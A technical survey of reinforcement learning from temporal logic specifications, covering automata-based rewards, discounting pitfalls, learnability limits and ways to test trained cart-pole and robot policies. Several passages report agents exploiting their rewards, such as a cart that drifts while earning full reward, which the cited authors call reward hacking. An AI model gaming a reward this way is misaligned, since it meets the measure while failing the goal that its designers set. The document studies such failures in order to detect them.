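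Adding a penalty for steps without progress made the problem worse. Of the three routes Kwon and colleagues compared, the one with the highest return then led straight into the yellow flag, because this ended the episode and the penalties after five steps. To fix this, they periodically check the success rate and, if it is low, raise the reward for progress the agent has not yet made. In the example, the reward for the last flag rises from 1 to 101. The route that finishes then has a return of about 13.9, while the unfinished route's return remains 0.39.

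### An automaton for "eventually stays"

A cart can complete F(a ∧ F p) in finitely many steps, but not F G p, because it could always leave the band later. The automaton therefore needs a rule for accepting infinite runs. Under the Büchi condition, it accepts runs that visit accepting stages infinitely often.

This works directly for recurrence, G F p. The automaton has two stages, Inside and Outside, which track the cart's position, and Inside is accepting. It is deterministic, meaning that its current stage and the trace determine the next stage.

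No deterministic automaton with a Büchi condition can express persistence, F G p. To see why, suppose there were one.

1. Take a cart that stays inside forever. The automaton must accept, so it reaches an accepting stage after some number of steps, n₁.
2. Change the trace so that the cart goes outside for one step after n₁ and then stays inside forever. This trace also satisfies F G p, so the automaton must reach an accepting stage again, at some later step n₂.
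3. Send the cart outside for one step after n₂ as well, and continue in the same way without end.

The final trace visits accepting stages infinitely often, so the automaton accepts it. But the cart also leaves infinitely often, so the trace violates F G p. The argument depends on determinism because changing the later part of a trace cannot alter the stages a deterministic automaton has already visited.

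The usual way around this is to let the automaton guess. It starts in a Waiting stage, where it can remain indefinitely whatever the cart does. At any step it may move to a Committed stage, guessing that the cart will stay inside the band from then on. Committed is the only accepting stage, and if the cart leaves the band after the commitment, the automaton moves permanently to a Failed stage. A trace satisfies F G p exactly when the automaton can commit at some step and never fail.

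The agent makes the guess during training. At each step it chooses a push and whether to commit, which Alur and colleagues describe as adding extra actions to the product. If it commits too early, the run fails, but committing late does no harm under F G p itself. The cart that swings between −0.8 and 0.8 every four seconds will fail within 0.86 seconds of committing, whenever it commits. With some automata, having to guess can lower the best achievable probability of satisfying the formula, because the agent must choose before it knows what a random system will do. Researchers therefore use good-for-MDPs automata, which avoid this loss.

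Another option is to keep the automaton deterministic and change the acceptance rule. A Rabin condition can require the run to visit Inside infinitely often and Outside only finitely often, which is exactly F G p. Sadigh and colleagues built their 2014 rewards from Rabin automata. According to *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023), Hahn and colleagues found counterexamples to that translation in a 2019 paper and switched to automata with guesses. "Only finitely often" is hard to turn into a reward because no fixed penalty per exit can both leave the final score unchanged after a single exit and reduce it to nothing after endless exits.

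### Why 1 per step near the centre can fail

A simpler idea is to drop the automaton and pay 1 for every step the cart spends near the centre. Consider one cart that is near for ten steps and then away forever, and another that is away for ten steps and then near forever. Only the cart that ends up near satisfies F G p. Their returns are

$$\frac{1-\gamma^{10}}{1-\gamma} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\gamma^{10}}{1-\gamma}$$

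| Behaviour | Return with γ = 0.9 | Return with γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten steps near, then away forever | 6.51 | 9.56 |
| Ten steps away, then near forever | 3.49 | 90.4 |

With γ = 0.9, the agent prefers the cart that leaves. The preference reverses at about γ = 0.933, where γ¹⁰ is one half. With γ = 0.99, the agent prefers the wrong cart again once the delay grows from ten steps to 69, or 1.4 seconds. Every discount factor below 1 has some delay at which this happens.

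When outcomes are random, discounted rewards can also favor a policy that is less likely to satisfy the specification. Jothimurugan and colleagues describe an agent with two ways to reach a goal. A gamble reaches it immediately half the time and otherwise never. A slow route has a chance ε of reaching it at each step, so it always succeeds eventually. With a reward of 1 for every step at the goal and γ = 0.99, the gamble has an expected return of 49.5. If ε is 0.001, the slow route's is only 8.9, although its satisfaction probability is 1 and the gamble's is 0.5. The slow route has the higher return only if its average wait is below 99 steps.

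A more complex reward would not solve this in general. Alur and colleagues proved that for the task "eventually reach the goal", no discounted reward works on every system, even if the reward can depend on the entire history. For any reward and discount factor fixed in advance, there are transition probabilities under which the policy with the highest return is less likely to reach the goal than another policy. The theorem also applies to reward machines with more stages.

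### Discounts that depend on the automaton

*Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an earlier paper by Bozkurt and other co-authors, uses one discount factor for accepting stages and another for non-accepting stages. In the version that Bozkurt and colleagues adopted in 2026, the designer picks a small number r. An accepting stage gives a reward of r and multiplies later rewards by 1 − r. Any other stage gives no reward and multiplies later rewards by 1 − r², which is much closer to 1.

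A run that is accepting at every step has a return of

$$r + r(1-r) + r(1-r)^2 + \cdots = 1$$

If the agent waits n steps before committing and then never fails, the return is (1 − r²)ⁿ. If it commits immediately and fails after n steps, the return is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. With ten steps, the two carts from the previous table compare as follows.

| r | Ten steps near, then away forever | Ten steps away, then near forever |
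|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.651 | 0.904 |
| 0.01 | 0.096 | 0.999 |
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.99999 |

As r shrinks, the return approaches 1 for the trace that satisfies the formula and 0 for the one that violates it. The average return over many runs then approaches the satisfaction probability. The 2019 paper proves this for Büchi conditions in general.

The second discount factor matters most for recurrence. A cart that comes inside for one step in every hundred satisfies G F p. If every step had the discount 1 − r, the cart's return would approach 0.01, the share of time it spends inside, as r shrinks. With the two discounts, the return rises from 0.51 at r = 0.01 to 0.91 at r = 0.001 and 0.99 at r = 0.0001.

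How small r must be depends on the system. In the example with the gamble, the slow route's return is now about ε/(ε + r²) and the gamble's is about one half, so the agent chooses correctly only if r² is less than ε. With r = 0.01, the slow route's return is 0.91 when ε is 0.001 but only 0.09 when ε is 0.00001. Alur and colleagues point out that every system has a setting that works, but this setting depends on the transition probabilities, which the agent doesn't know. Hahn and colleagues' method has the same difficulty. It ends the run as a success with a small probability at each accepting visit, and how small that probability must be also depends on the system.

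In practice, people choose a value of r that seems safe. An extremely small r has its own drawback, because at r = 0.001 the agent has to weigh consequences about a million steps ahead, while a Gymnasium episode lasts 500 steps.

### What no finite amount of training can guarantee

In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved a limit that applies even to algorithms that don't use discounted rewards. They use the PAC ("probably approximately correct") standard, in which the user chooses an error ε and a failure probability δ. After N sampled steps, the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a policy whose satisfaction probability is within ε of the best possible. N may grow with the size of the system and the precision the user asks for, but not with the unknown transition probabilities.

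They prove that such an algorithm exists for an LTL formula if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the formula is true. F p, G p, G F p and F G p do not meet this condition.

The proof uses pairs of systems that look alike. For F G p, imagine a cart with two motor settings, both of which hold it near the centre. At each step, one setting has a tiny chance p̂ of locking the cart in place at the centre for good, and the other has the same chance of throwing it off the track for good. The agent doesn't know which is which. Until it has seen a lock or a crash, it can only guess, and the chance of seeing neither in N steps is (1 − p̂)ᴺ. This gives the lower bound

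$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-\hat{p})}$$

For δ = 0.1, the agent needs at least 161 steps if p̂ is 0.01, about 16,000 if it is 0.0001, and 1.6 million if it is one in a million. Since p̂ is unknown, no number of steps is enough for every case.

The infinite horizon makes the ignorance harmful. If p̂ is one in a million, the wrong setting is certain to crash the cart over an infinite run, but it causes a crash in only 0.05% of 500-step episodes, so either setting is nearly optimal for episodes of that length.

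Alur and colleagues independently proved a similar result for "always" formulas. Their result covers fewer formulas, but it also rules out algorithms that need an enormous number of samples, whereas Yang and colleagues consider only algorithms for which N grows no faster than a polynomial. When Yang and colleagues lowered the critical probability in one of their example systems from 0.1 to 0.001, existing algorithms needed increasingly more samples to produce a near-optimal policy 90% of the time.

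The theorem shows that there is no general rule for when to stop training and be confident in the result. It concerns the worst case over all systems with finitely many states, so training may still succeed on the simulated cart, which has no rare hidden crashes.

### Ways around the theorem

The simplest way is to use a formula with a time limit, such as G[250,500] p. In Jothimurugan and colleagues' construction, the reward is 1 at the last step if the trace satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. Because every reward arrives at step 500, discounting multiplies every policy's return by the same factor, so the policy with the highest return also has the highest probability of satisfying the formula. The automaton has to store only the time and whether the cart has already broken the rule, but the agent still gets only one reward per episode.

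If the goal really is infinite, some knowledge about the system can help. Yang and colleagues cite an algorithm whose user supplies the smallest nonzero transition probability, which stops p̂ from being arbitrarily small. Another requires the time the system takes to reach a steady state. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) relies on a bound on how quickly a run cycles through the states it will keep revisiting. These bounds are reasonable for a simulator whose rules are written down. For a physical cart, the smallest probability might belong to a motor fault that nobody has seen yet. Other algorithms return a policy with whatever error bound they can justify, but that bound may be 1, which guarantees nothing.

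Discounted logics change the goal instead. In a discounted version of LTL, an event counts for less the later it happens, and Jothimurugan and colleagues note that such formulas translate directly into discounted rewards. This gives up the ordinary LTL meaning of "eventually", where a delay of a million steps makes no difference. The loss may be small, because the person who asked for the cart to eventually stay near the centre probably wanted it to settle fairly soon. The discounted formula could therefore be closer to the intention than F G p is.

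A related idea, eventual discounting, discounts only the steps that earn a reward, so waiting does not lower the return. With γ = 0.9, spending ten steps away and then staying near forever gives a return of 10, the same as being near from the start. Spending ten steps near and then staying away forever gives 6.51. But a policy that always leaves after ten steps still beats one that stays near forever with probability 0.6 and otherwise never gets near, which has an expected return of 6.

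### Average rewards

A designer can also drop discounting and use the average reward, which is the long-run mean of the rewards in an infinite run. The first ten steps then make no difference. A reward of 1 for each step near the centre gives an average of 0 to the cart that leaves and 1 to the cart that arrives and stays. But the swinging cart averages 0.43 even though it violates F G p, and a cart that comes inside for one step in every hundred averages 0.01 even though it satisfies G F p. Alur and colleagues proved that with average rewards, no machine that reads only "inside" or "outside" can work for G F p on every system. They left open whether a machine that reads the system's full state could.

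Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation*, showed that a reward machine can translate a temporal logic formula into average reward while preserving optimality. Their machine identifies loops in the product of the environment and the automaton. Each loop is a set of states where the agent can stay forever by taking one prescribed action in each state, and where doing so satisfies the formula. The machine gives a reward of 1 at every step while the agent follows the prescribed actions in such a loop, and 0 otherwise. A cart that has to come inside only once every hundred steps can therefore average 1, instead of the 0.01 it would average if rewarded only for coming inside. The possible transitions aren't known in advance, so the machine records every transition seen so far and revises the loops when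 a new one appears.

A policy's average reward is provably never higher than its satisfaction probability, and for every policy there is another whose average reward is at least as high as the first one's satisfaction probability. A policy within ε of the best average reward is therefore also within ε of the best satisfaction probability.

To learn such a policy, Le and colleagues solve a series of discounted problems. In round k, the discount factor is 1 − 1/k, the allowed error is 1/k, and the allowed chance of failure is 1/k². Round 100, for example, uses γ = 0.99 and may fail with probability at most 0.0001. The allowed chances of failure add up to less than 1.65 over all rounds, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail, and from some round on, every learned policy is optimal.

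This is compatible with the theorem of Yang and colleagues because nobody can tell when that round has come. The method is also far from practical, because the number of stages grows exponentially with the number of possible transitions. If a designer divided each of the cart's four state variables into ten cells, there would be at least 20,000 transitions to record as seen or unseen, giving up to 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰ different records.

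Later work has concentrated on the simpler goal F p. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) also aims for policies that become optimal in the limit. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (October 2026) studies a standard learning algorithm on systems without regions where the agent can circulate forever. A cart that can balance at the centre indefinitely has such a region, so persistence goals need methods that can handle these regions.

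### Reward machines for signal temporal logic

Time limits make the automaton more complicated. Take the requirement that from some point on, whenever the cart leaves the centre, it comes back within one second:

$$F\,G\,(\neg p \rightarrow F_{[0,1]}\, p)$$

Every step the cart spends outside starts another one-second timer, so many timers can run at once. In August 2026, Bozkurt and colleagues published a method that turns STL formulas like this one into reward machines.

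Their automaton has a clock and can branch in two ways. Where the formula offers a choice, the agent picks a branch with an extra action, as it does when it commits under F G p. Where the formula requires several conditions at once, the automaton splits into copies, all of which must succeed. In this example, the agent first commits to the claim that every later exit will be short. When the cart leaves, one copy continues to check for later exits, and another starts a clock at zero. If the cart returns in time, the timed copy moves permanently to an accepting stage. Otherwise, it moves permanently to a rejecting one.

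The machine keeps the copies in a memory list. Each entry has a clock reading and a share for each stage, and all the shares add up to 1. A split divides a share equally between the copies. The reward at each step is r times the total share in accepting stages. Adding the list to the agent's state makes the reward Markov.

The method accounts for robustness by treating predicates as partly true near their boundaries. In the paper's example, the target region runs from 3 to 5 and r is 0.1. At position 3.1, the predicate is 0.6 true. The remaining 0.4 counts as an exit and is split equally, with 0.2 going to the watching copy and 0.2 to a new timer. The reward falls from 0.1 to 0.08, which gives the agent a reason to stay further from the edge.

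The experiments used five simulated systems: the cart-pole, two simple robot arms, a more realistic arm and a robotic hand. The full task, whose printed formula contains the sign error, was to visit two targets in order, stay in the safe range, and return to the central region within 30 steps of each visit. A simpler version left out the return.

All the agents used the learning algorithm PPO. The baselines were trained on the robustness score at every step and had a different kind of memory. Some received the last 5, 50 or 500 values of x, and another used a recurrent neural network, which learns what to retain.

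Without the 30-step limit, the reward-machine agents quickly reached 100% satisfaction and beat the baselines on every system except the realistic arm, where the baselines were competitive. With the limit, the baselines got much worse, while the reward-machine agents remained at or near 100%. A version with true-or-false predicates satisfied the formula about as often but usually by smaller margins.

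This is good evidence that the method works as a whole, but it doesn't show which part is responsible, because the baselines differed in both memory and reward. The published learning curves also pass through a filter that replaces each value with the highest one nearby, which makes any method whose performance fluctuates look better than it is. The cart-pole test also has little to do with balancing. Bozkurt and colleagues removed Gymnasium's own reward and ended episodes early only when the cart left the safe range, and their formula includes only the cart's position, so nothing rewarded the agent for keeping the pole up.

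### What a return of 1 proves

Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy that achieves the maximum return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. This follows because a return of 1 requires the full reward r at every step, so the entire share must be in accepting stages throughout, and the run meets the Büchi condition.

The condition is much stronger than it looks. Suppose the cart starts away from the centre, takes 100 steps to get there and then stays forever. It satisfies F G p with certainty, but the automaton has to wait for those 100 steps. With r = 0.01, the return is 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.99. No policy can do better if the cart needs at least 100 steps to arrive, so the proposition does not apply to this cart. For F G p, a return of 1 implies G p, which means the cart was never outside the centre.

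The proposition doesn't apply to the experiments either. Both versions of the task require x to travel to two targets, and that part of the formula cannot be accepting until x has reached them, so a return of 1 is impossible on all five systems. The experiments also set both discount factors to 0.99 for simplicity. With those values, taking 100 steps to reach the centre lowers the best possible return under F G p to 0.37 of the maximum, and return is no longer closely linked to satisfaction probability.

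A return slightly below 1 can also hide a violation, because of how the machine divides the shares. Suppose that, under the one-second rule with true-or-false predicates, the cart leaves the band for ten steps and returns in time. Each step outside halves the share that later exits can affect, so only 1/1024 of it is left. The rest is in the permanent accepting stage, where the cart's behavior no longer affects it. If the cart later leaves for good, it violates the formula but loses only about a thousandth of its remaining reward. The agents in the experiments learned to return anyway, but their task required only two visits to a target. An agent that had to keep returning for much longer would have almost no incentive to continue.

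## Testing whether the trained policy does what was meant

A high return shows that an agent is good at collecting its reward, but not that the reward matches the formula or that the formula matches the intention, because the return is calculated from the reward the agent trained on. Even a return just below the maximum can hide a violation, as with the method in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026). A proper test therefore also needs two measurements that don't depend on the reward.

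### Three measurements

Suppose an agent has trained in 500-step episodes on a reward for

$$G_{[250,500]}\,p \;\wedge\; G_{[0,500]}\,(u \wedge |x| < 2.4)$$

where p means that the cart is within 0.5 of the centre and u means that the pole is within 12° of vertical. The designer stops the training, runs the policy many times and records three things.

1. The return, with the same reward and episode length as in training. A return of 430 means little by itself, so the designer also needs a reference controller, such as a simple hand-written one whose behaviour the person has watched and accepted, and computes its return under the same reward.
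2. The satisfaction rate, which is the share of runs on which the formula is true, on runs much longer than the training episodes. For runs of 5,000 steps, each 500 in the formula becomes 5,000.
3. A measure of the intention that played no part in the reward. For the cart, this could be how far its average position shifts from one ten-second stretch to the next, or the verdict of the person who set the goal after watching recordings.

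The longer runs catch slow failures. A cart might balance its pole perfectly but roll to the right at 0.04 units per second. By step 500 it has rolled only 0.4 units, so it satisfies the original formula and earns all 500 points of the usual reward. It leaves the band at step 625 and reaches the end of the track at step 3,000.

A run that ends early because the pole fell has to count as a failure, or a policy can pass by dropping the pole early. Gymnasium starts every episode near the centre, which tests "stays" but not "eventually", so some runs should start further out, for example at x = 1. (A policy that never practised there may fail for that reason alone.) At 95% confidence, 100 successes in 100 runs are still compatible with a failure rate of about 3%, and 1,000 successes in 1,000 runs with a rate of about 0.3%.

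### What each result points to

In this table, a return is high if it at least matches the reference controller's.

| Return | Formula satisfied | Intention met | Step to check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | no | no | reward to policy |
| high | no | no | formula to reward |
| either | yes | no | intention to sentence, or sentence to formula |
| either | no | yes | sentence to formula |
| low | yes | yes | formula to reward |
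| high | yes | yes | no fault found |

If the trained policy fails every check and a reference controller earns more reward, training missed a better policy. If no reference controller can satisfy the formula either, the formula may be impossible to satisfy, which a satisfiability check should have caught earlier.

A high return with a violated formula means that the reward is higher for the wrong behaviour. The quantitative monitor for F G p has this fault, since a cart that keeps swinging out of the band can earn a higher return than one that stays inside it. More training would only make the agent better at swinging. Before changing the reward, however, the designer should repeat the test at the training length. If the policy satisfies the formula for 500 steps and fails only later, the cause is probably that training episodes ended at step 500, so the agent's return did not depend on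 what happened afterwards.

When a run satisfies the formula but the person objects, either the English sentence or its translation is at fault. To find out which, the designer can show the run to somebody who has seen only the sentence and ask whether the run obeys it. A cart parked at the centre with its pole hanging down obeys "eventually the cart stays near the centre", so the sentence left something out. A cart that swings back and forth forever satisfies G F p but doesn't obey the sentence, so the translation is wrong.

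If the person is happy with the behaviour but the formula is false, the formula is usually too strict. For example, G p is false for a cart that leaves the band just once, early on. If the person is happy and the formula is true but the return is low, the low return is harmless for this policy. However, the reward undervalues good behaviour and may lead the next training run to different behaviour.

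The table gives only the first place to look, since two faults can occur together or cancel out.

### The drifting cart

In *Structured Reward Shaping using Signal Temporal Logic specifications*, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh (2019) observed that agents trained on their version of the usual cart-pole reward typically let the cart drift. The reward is 1 for each step with the pole within 12° and the cart within 2 units of the centre, and −10 otherwise. With steps of 0.02 seconds, a 500-step episode lasts ten seconds, so a cart can roll at almost 0.2 units per second throughout and never lose a point. They call this reward hacking, because gradual drift can be unsafe in a physical system. They argue that stricter limits in the same reward would leave too few rewarded states and make training take longer.

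The discount factor of 0.95 probably made the drift worse, because it shrinks a penalty two seconds ahead to 0.6% of its size. The limit would barely affect an agent drifting at 0.2 units per second until the agent was 0.4 units away.

Their replacement was the formula

$$G\big(F(|\dot x| < 0.01) \,\wedge\, |\theta| < 2^\circ \,\wedge\, |x| < 0.5\big)$$

where ẋ is the cart's velocity and θ is the pole's angle. In English, they write that the pole and cart must stay within their limits throughout and that the cart must "eventually" have a speed below 0.01. That asks for one slow moment. In the formula, the F is inside the G, so the cart has to slow down again and again. Neither version requires the cart to stay slow, which would be F G(|ẋ| < 0.01).

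A cart that rocks inside the band shows the difference. Suppose it moves smoothly between −0.4 and 0.4, taking eight seconds for a full cycle. The pole leans at most about 1.4°, so the cart stays within both limits. It reaches 0.31 units per second but stops for an instant at each turn, so in continuous time it satisfies the formula forever.

Sampling every 0.02 seconds could miss those instants. Near a turn, the cart's speed is its acceleration a multiplied by the time from the turn, so the cart is slow for 0.02/a seconds. If a is above 1, this period is shorter than the sampling step and can fall between two samples. For the rocking cart, a is only 0.25, so the slow period lasts 0.08 seconds and contains about four samples. Sampling therefore doesn't stop this cart from satisfying the formula.

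The simulated cart doesn't move this smoothly, however. Each push is 10 newtons on a cart and pole weighing 1.1 kilograms together, and it changes the cart's speed by about 0.195 units per second. The range that counts as slow, from −0.01 to 0.01, is only a tenth as wide as that jump. This causes errors in both directions:

- A cart that starts with a speed of 0.05 and hovers near the centre will record speeds of about 0.05, −0.145 and 0.245. It may go a long time without recording a slow step, although it isn't drifting at all.
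- A cart whose speed alternates between 0 and 0.195 is slow at every second step. It also travels right at almost 0.1 units per second on average and leaves the band after about five seconds.

The momentary speed is therefore a poor indicator of drift in this simulator. The test detects drift mainly through the condition |x| < 0.5, which a steady drift must eventually violate. Over 500 steps, a drift of nearly 0.05 units per second from the centre would still satisfy the condition, but a longer test run would detect it.

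### Scoring a short window

The reward in the 2019 paper isn't the robustness of the whole episode. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh objected that such a score gives every state in an episode the same credit or blame. They instead collect a short stretch of the trace, remove the outermost G or F from the formula, and score what remains at each step of the stretch. If the stretch runs from step i to step i + τ and φ is the formula without its outer operator, the reward is

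$$r_t = \rho\big(\varphi,\; x[t : i+\tau],\; t\big), \qquad i \le t \le i+\tau$$

where x[t : i+τ] is the part of the stretch from step t onward. For the cart, τ was 15, so the agent received its rewards after a delay of at most 0.3 seconds. They also replaced the usual minimums and maximums with products and sums, scaled so that the scores lie between 0 and 1.

This gives the agent much more frequent feedback, but it changes the task. Without the outer operator, F p and G p produce the same reward, the present margin of p. F G p and G F p still produce different rewards. With ordinary robustness, F G p would reward the lowest margin of p in the rest of the stretch, and G F p would reward the highest.

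The window also limits "eventually" to the steps left in the stretch. At the start of a stretch, F(|ẋ| < 0.01) means that the cart is slow at some point within the next 0.3 seconds, and at the last step it means that the cart is slow now. The smoothly rocking cart reverses direction only once every four seconds, so it would meet this condition on fewer than 10% of steps. The reward therefore discourages rocking that the formula allows, and is probably closer than the formula to what Balakrishnan and Deshmukh wanted. But this effect depends on an arbitrary buffer length, and the same moment can get a different reward depending on where it falls in the buffer.

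In their second task, flying a simulated drone to a goal, the window conflicts with the formula. The drone has to get within 5 cm of the goal within five seconds. The simulator runs at 200 steps per second and the window was 100 steps long, so the reward covered at most the next half second.

The cart-pole results don't show whether the new reward stopped the drift. The paper plots average episode length and average total reward. The agent trained with the STL reward kept the pole up for longer early in training, which is good evidence that the agent learns to balance faster with that reward. But an agent that drifts can also last all 500 steps, and the paper doesn't report the cart's position, speed or drift, or how often the formula was true.

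Comparing total rewards adds little, because each agent collected rewards from a different function. *Structured Rewarding using STL*, a poster on the same work, still lists the larger total as an advantage. In the drone experiment, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh rescaled the two rewards before comparing them, but the rescaled rewards don't show which drone flew closer to its goal.

### Later measures of success

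Researchers have since reported more often whether trained policies satisfy their specifications. In *Training Agents to Satisfy Timed and Untimed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Reinforcement Learning*, Hamilton, Robinette and Johnson (2022) presented STLGym, a tool that converts specifications into rewards, and reused some specifications from Balakrishnan and Deshmukh. They report that STLGym trained agents to satisfy specifications better than traditional rewards did, and could also refine behaviour an agent had already learned. Even when the formula is fixed, the reward depends on user-defined weights, which default to 1, and different weights can favour different policies.

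*TGPO* (2025) describes a training method for STL tasks that break down into several subgoals. It compares methods by task success rate in five environments, from simple navigation to a walking four-legged robot, and reports an average improvement of 31.6% over the best earlier method. Success rate is much more informative than return here, but it measures only whether the agent met the specification, so it can't detect a specification that misstates the intended goal.

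A measure can also have a misleading name. *Reinforcement Learning Agent Training with Goals for Real World Tasks* (Zhao and Campos, 2021) describes a goal language for Microsoft's Bonsai platform that reads almost like English. Its "drive" goal means getting into a target range quickly and staying there as much as possible, which is close to the cart goal. The software translates it into a formula with G outside F, which requires only that the system keep returning to the range, although staying there calls for F G.

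For each "drive" goal, Zhao and Campos also report the percentage of steps spent in the range and the longest time taken to reach it. These would reveal the mistake, because the cart that swings between −0.8 and 0.8 spends less than half its time in the range. Their headline number, the "goal satisfaction rate", would be less useful. It is a score from 0 to 1 that falls as the time spent outside the range and the distance from it increase, not the share of successful runs. With distances divided by half the track's length, the swinging cart would score around 95%.

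### When training stalls

*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, April 2026) has an example of a fault in the last step, from reward to policy. A cart has to visit region A (−0.7 to −0.5), then move to region B (0.5 to 0.7) and stay there with its pole up. A reward machine gives 1 per step at first, 2 once the cart has reached A, and 10 while it is in B.

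The researchers trained ten agents this way. Some ended with returns of around 800 because they went to A and then stayed on the left, collecting 2 points per step. The reward wasn't at fault, since an agent in B earns five times as much, but these agents had not explored far enough to discover that. Leaving a safe position also risks dropping the pole.

The remedy was a second reward machine that ends the episode when this formula becomes true:

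$$F_{[100,200]}\; G_{[0,300]}\,(x < 0)$$

The rule detects a cart that stays left of the centre for 300 steps in a row, starting somewhere between steps 100 and 200. It can trigger no earlier than step 400, so a stuck agent loses at most about 100 steps of reward, or 200 points. The agent can avoid this loss by touching x = 0 once between steps 200 and 400, but that also takes it halfway to B. A cart that is in B by step 200 never triggers the rule, so the rule removes the bad policy without lowering the return of the good one. With the second machine, all ten agents reached returns of about 3,000.

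Gómez Ruiz and colleagues take a return of 3,000 to mean that the agent completed the task. The cart earns 10 points per step in B and about 2 elsewhere, so this return corresponds to roughly 250 of the 500 steps in B. A cart that arrives at step 250 and stays would earn this, but so could one that arrives earlier and keeps leaving. The paper shows one successful episode but doesn't report how often the cart satisfies "stay in B".

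Their driving experiment tests this better. The reward machine uses formulas that cover at most 10 steps, such as one for being too close to the car ahead for 10 steps. Every 100,000 training steps, the researchers ran 100 test episodes and also checked longer formulas, including F[0,85] G[0,15] *right*, which requires the car to be in the right-hand lane at some point within 85 steps and stay there for the next 15. This formula held more often when the designer changed the penalty for staying out of that lane. Since the reward and the test share the predicate *right*, a wrong definition of the lane would affect both.

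### Repairing a specification that teaches poorly

Sometimes the formula is acceptable but gives the agent too little guidance. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) presents AutoSpec, a tool for repairing such formulas. It works with SPECTRL, the small task language with "achieve" and "ensuring", and treats a task as a graph of stages. In each stage, the agent must reach one region while avoiding another. If a stage's success rate is below a threshold, AutoSpec examines recorded attempts and tries four changes to the specification in order. The paper tests these changes in simulated buildings with many rooms.

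| Change | Problem in the test | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink the target to the part that agents have reached | part of the target is a trap | 15% | 85% |
| Enlarge the area to avoid | the shortest route is dangerous | 30% | 75% |
| Add a waypoint | the route is too long to learn at once | 20% | 90% |
| Keep only the starting states that led to success | some starts lead nowhere | 40% | 80% |
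| Add a route through another stage | the direct route is blocked | 0% | no figure given |

In a test with 100 rooms in random layouts, AutoSpec raised success from about 20% to 60%, and the average running time rose from 240 to 390 seconds. AutoSpec needs some successful attempts to learn from. When the training algorithm spread its exploration over all the stages at once, several stages had no successful attempts, and AutoSpec could not repair them.

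Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every trace that satisfies the repaired specification also satisfies the original. This prevents AutoSpec from making a task easier by dropping a requirement, but it doesn't bring the specification closer to what was meant. If the original formula omits the pole, AutoSpec has no information that the pole matters. And if early attempts reach only the right half of the band, AutoSpec could shrink "near the centre" to positions between 0.1 and 0.4. A cart that parks at 0.3 would then satisfy both formulas, even though the intended goal didn't include parking off-centre.

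Changing the starting states partway through a task can lead the previous stage to end in a better state for the next one. But changing them at the very beginning may raise the success rate only by leaving out the hard starts, so the final test should use the original specification and all the original starting positions.

### When a predicate misreads the state

So far the cart's position has been known exactly. A robot with a camera has to estimate whether a predicate is true, and if the reward and the satisfaction test use the same estimate, they share its errors. Suppose the cart's position sensor reads 0.3 too low. A cart parked at x = 0.7 appears to be at 0.4, so it receives the reward and passes every formula test even though it is outside the band. Only an independent measurement, such as one made with a ruler on the track, would show the error.

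Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) tested for this directly in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*. They used labelled recordings of trajectories to train a neural network to recognise simple facts, such as whether the robot had lifted a box. They then trained an agent on reward machines built from the network's outputs, without showing it the true labels or rewards. After training, they scored the agent's behaviour with the true labels.

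The method performed well. In an image-based grid world, agents completed a three-part sequence in every test episode and scored 0.94 out of 1 on a harder task with six objects. In a simulated robot scene, one task was to lift a red box and hold it for as long as possible, which resembles the "stays" requirement in the cart goal. Agents averaged 1,538 points on this task, compared with 736 for the best recorded example. They scored 0.61 out of 1 on another task, finding a green box in a drawer and lifting it.

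A baseline in the same study failed in the way this test is designed to catch. It learned to predict the reward for each whole task instead of recognising simple facts. In the robot scene, its agent earned a high return under its own reward model, so the training curve alone would have suggested success, but it earned almost nothing under the true labels.

The true labels came from hand-written rules in a simulator, so checking was easy. For a physical robot, somebody would have to label a sample of test runs by hand. Li, Klassen and colleagues also point out that the propositions themselves can be ambiguous. If the person meant 0.1 by "near" and the labeller assumed 0.5, even labels that follow the labeller's definition perfectly don't capture what the person meant.

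### Reward code without a formula

A language model can also write the reward as a program, without using temporal logic. EUREKA, an earlier system of this kind, reads the simulator's source code, writes several reward functions, trains an agent on each and improves the best one. A person must supply the measure of success. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, introduced LEARN-Opt, in which language models also choose that measure from a description of the system and the task.

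The cart-pole task was to keep the pole balanced upright. The researchers ran each system ten times, then trained agents on each resulting reward with four new random seeds. They scored the agents by the pole's mean squared angle, where lower is better. The last column converts this score into a typical lean, assuming the angles are in radians.

| Reward | Mean squared angle | Typical lean |
|---|---|---|
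| Simulator's default | 0.0048 | 4.0° |
| EUREKA, average of ten | 0.0050 | 4.1° |
| EUREKA, best of ten | 0.0045 | 3.9° |
| LEARN-Opt, average of ten | 0.0056 | 4.3° |
| LEARN-Opt, best of ten | 0.0034 | 3.3° |

The average reward from either system was worse than the default, and Cardenoso and Caarls conclude that users need several runs to find a good one. The best result is slightly overstated, because they picked it using the same four seeds they report. When LEARN-Opt was given the human measure of success, its best reward on this task was about as good as without it, and its average was worse, at 0.0069.

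One strength of this scoring is that LEARN-Opt had no access to the angle measure while choosing rewards, so the measure was an independent test, whereas EUREKA used it during the search. But the measure ignores the cart's position, so the drifting cart that worried Balakrishnan and Deshmukh would score perfectly as long as its pole stayed vertical.

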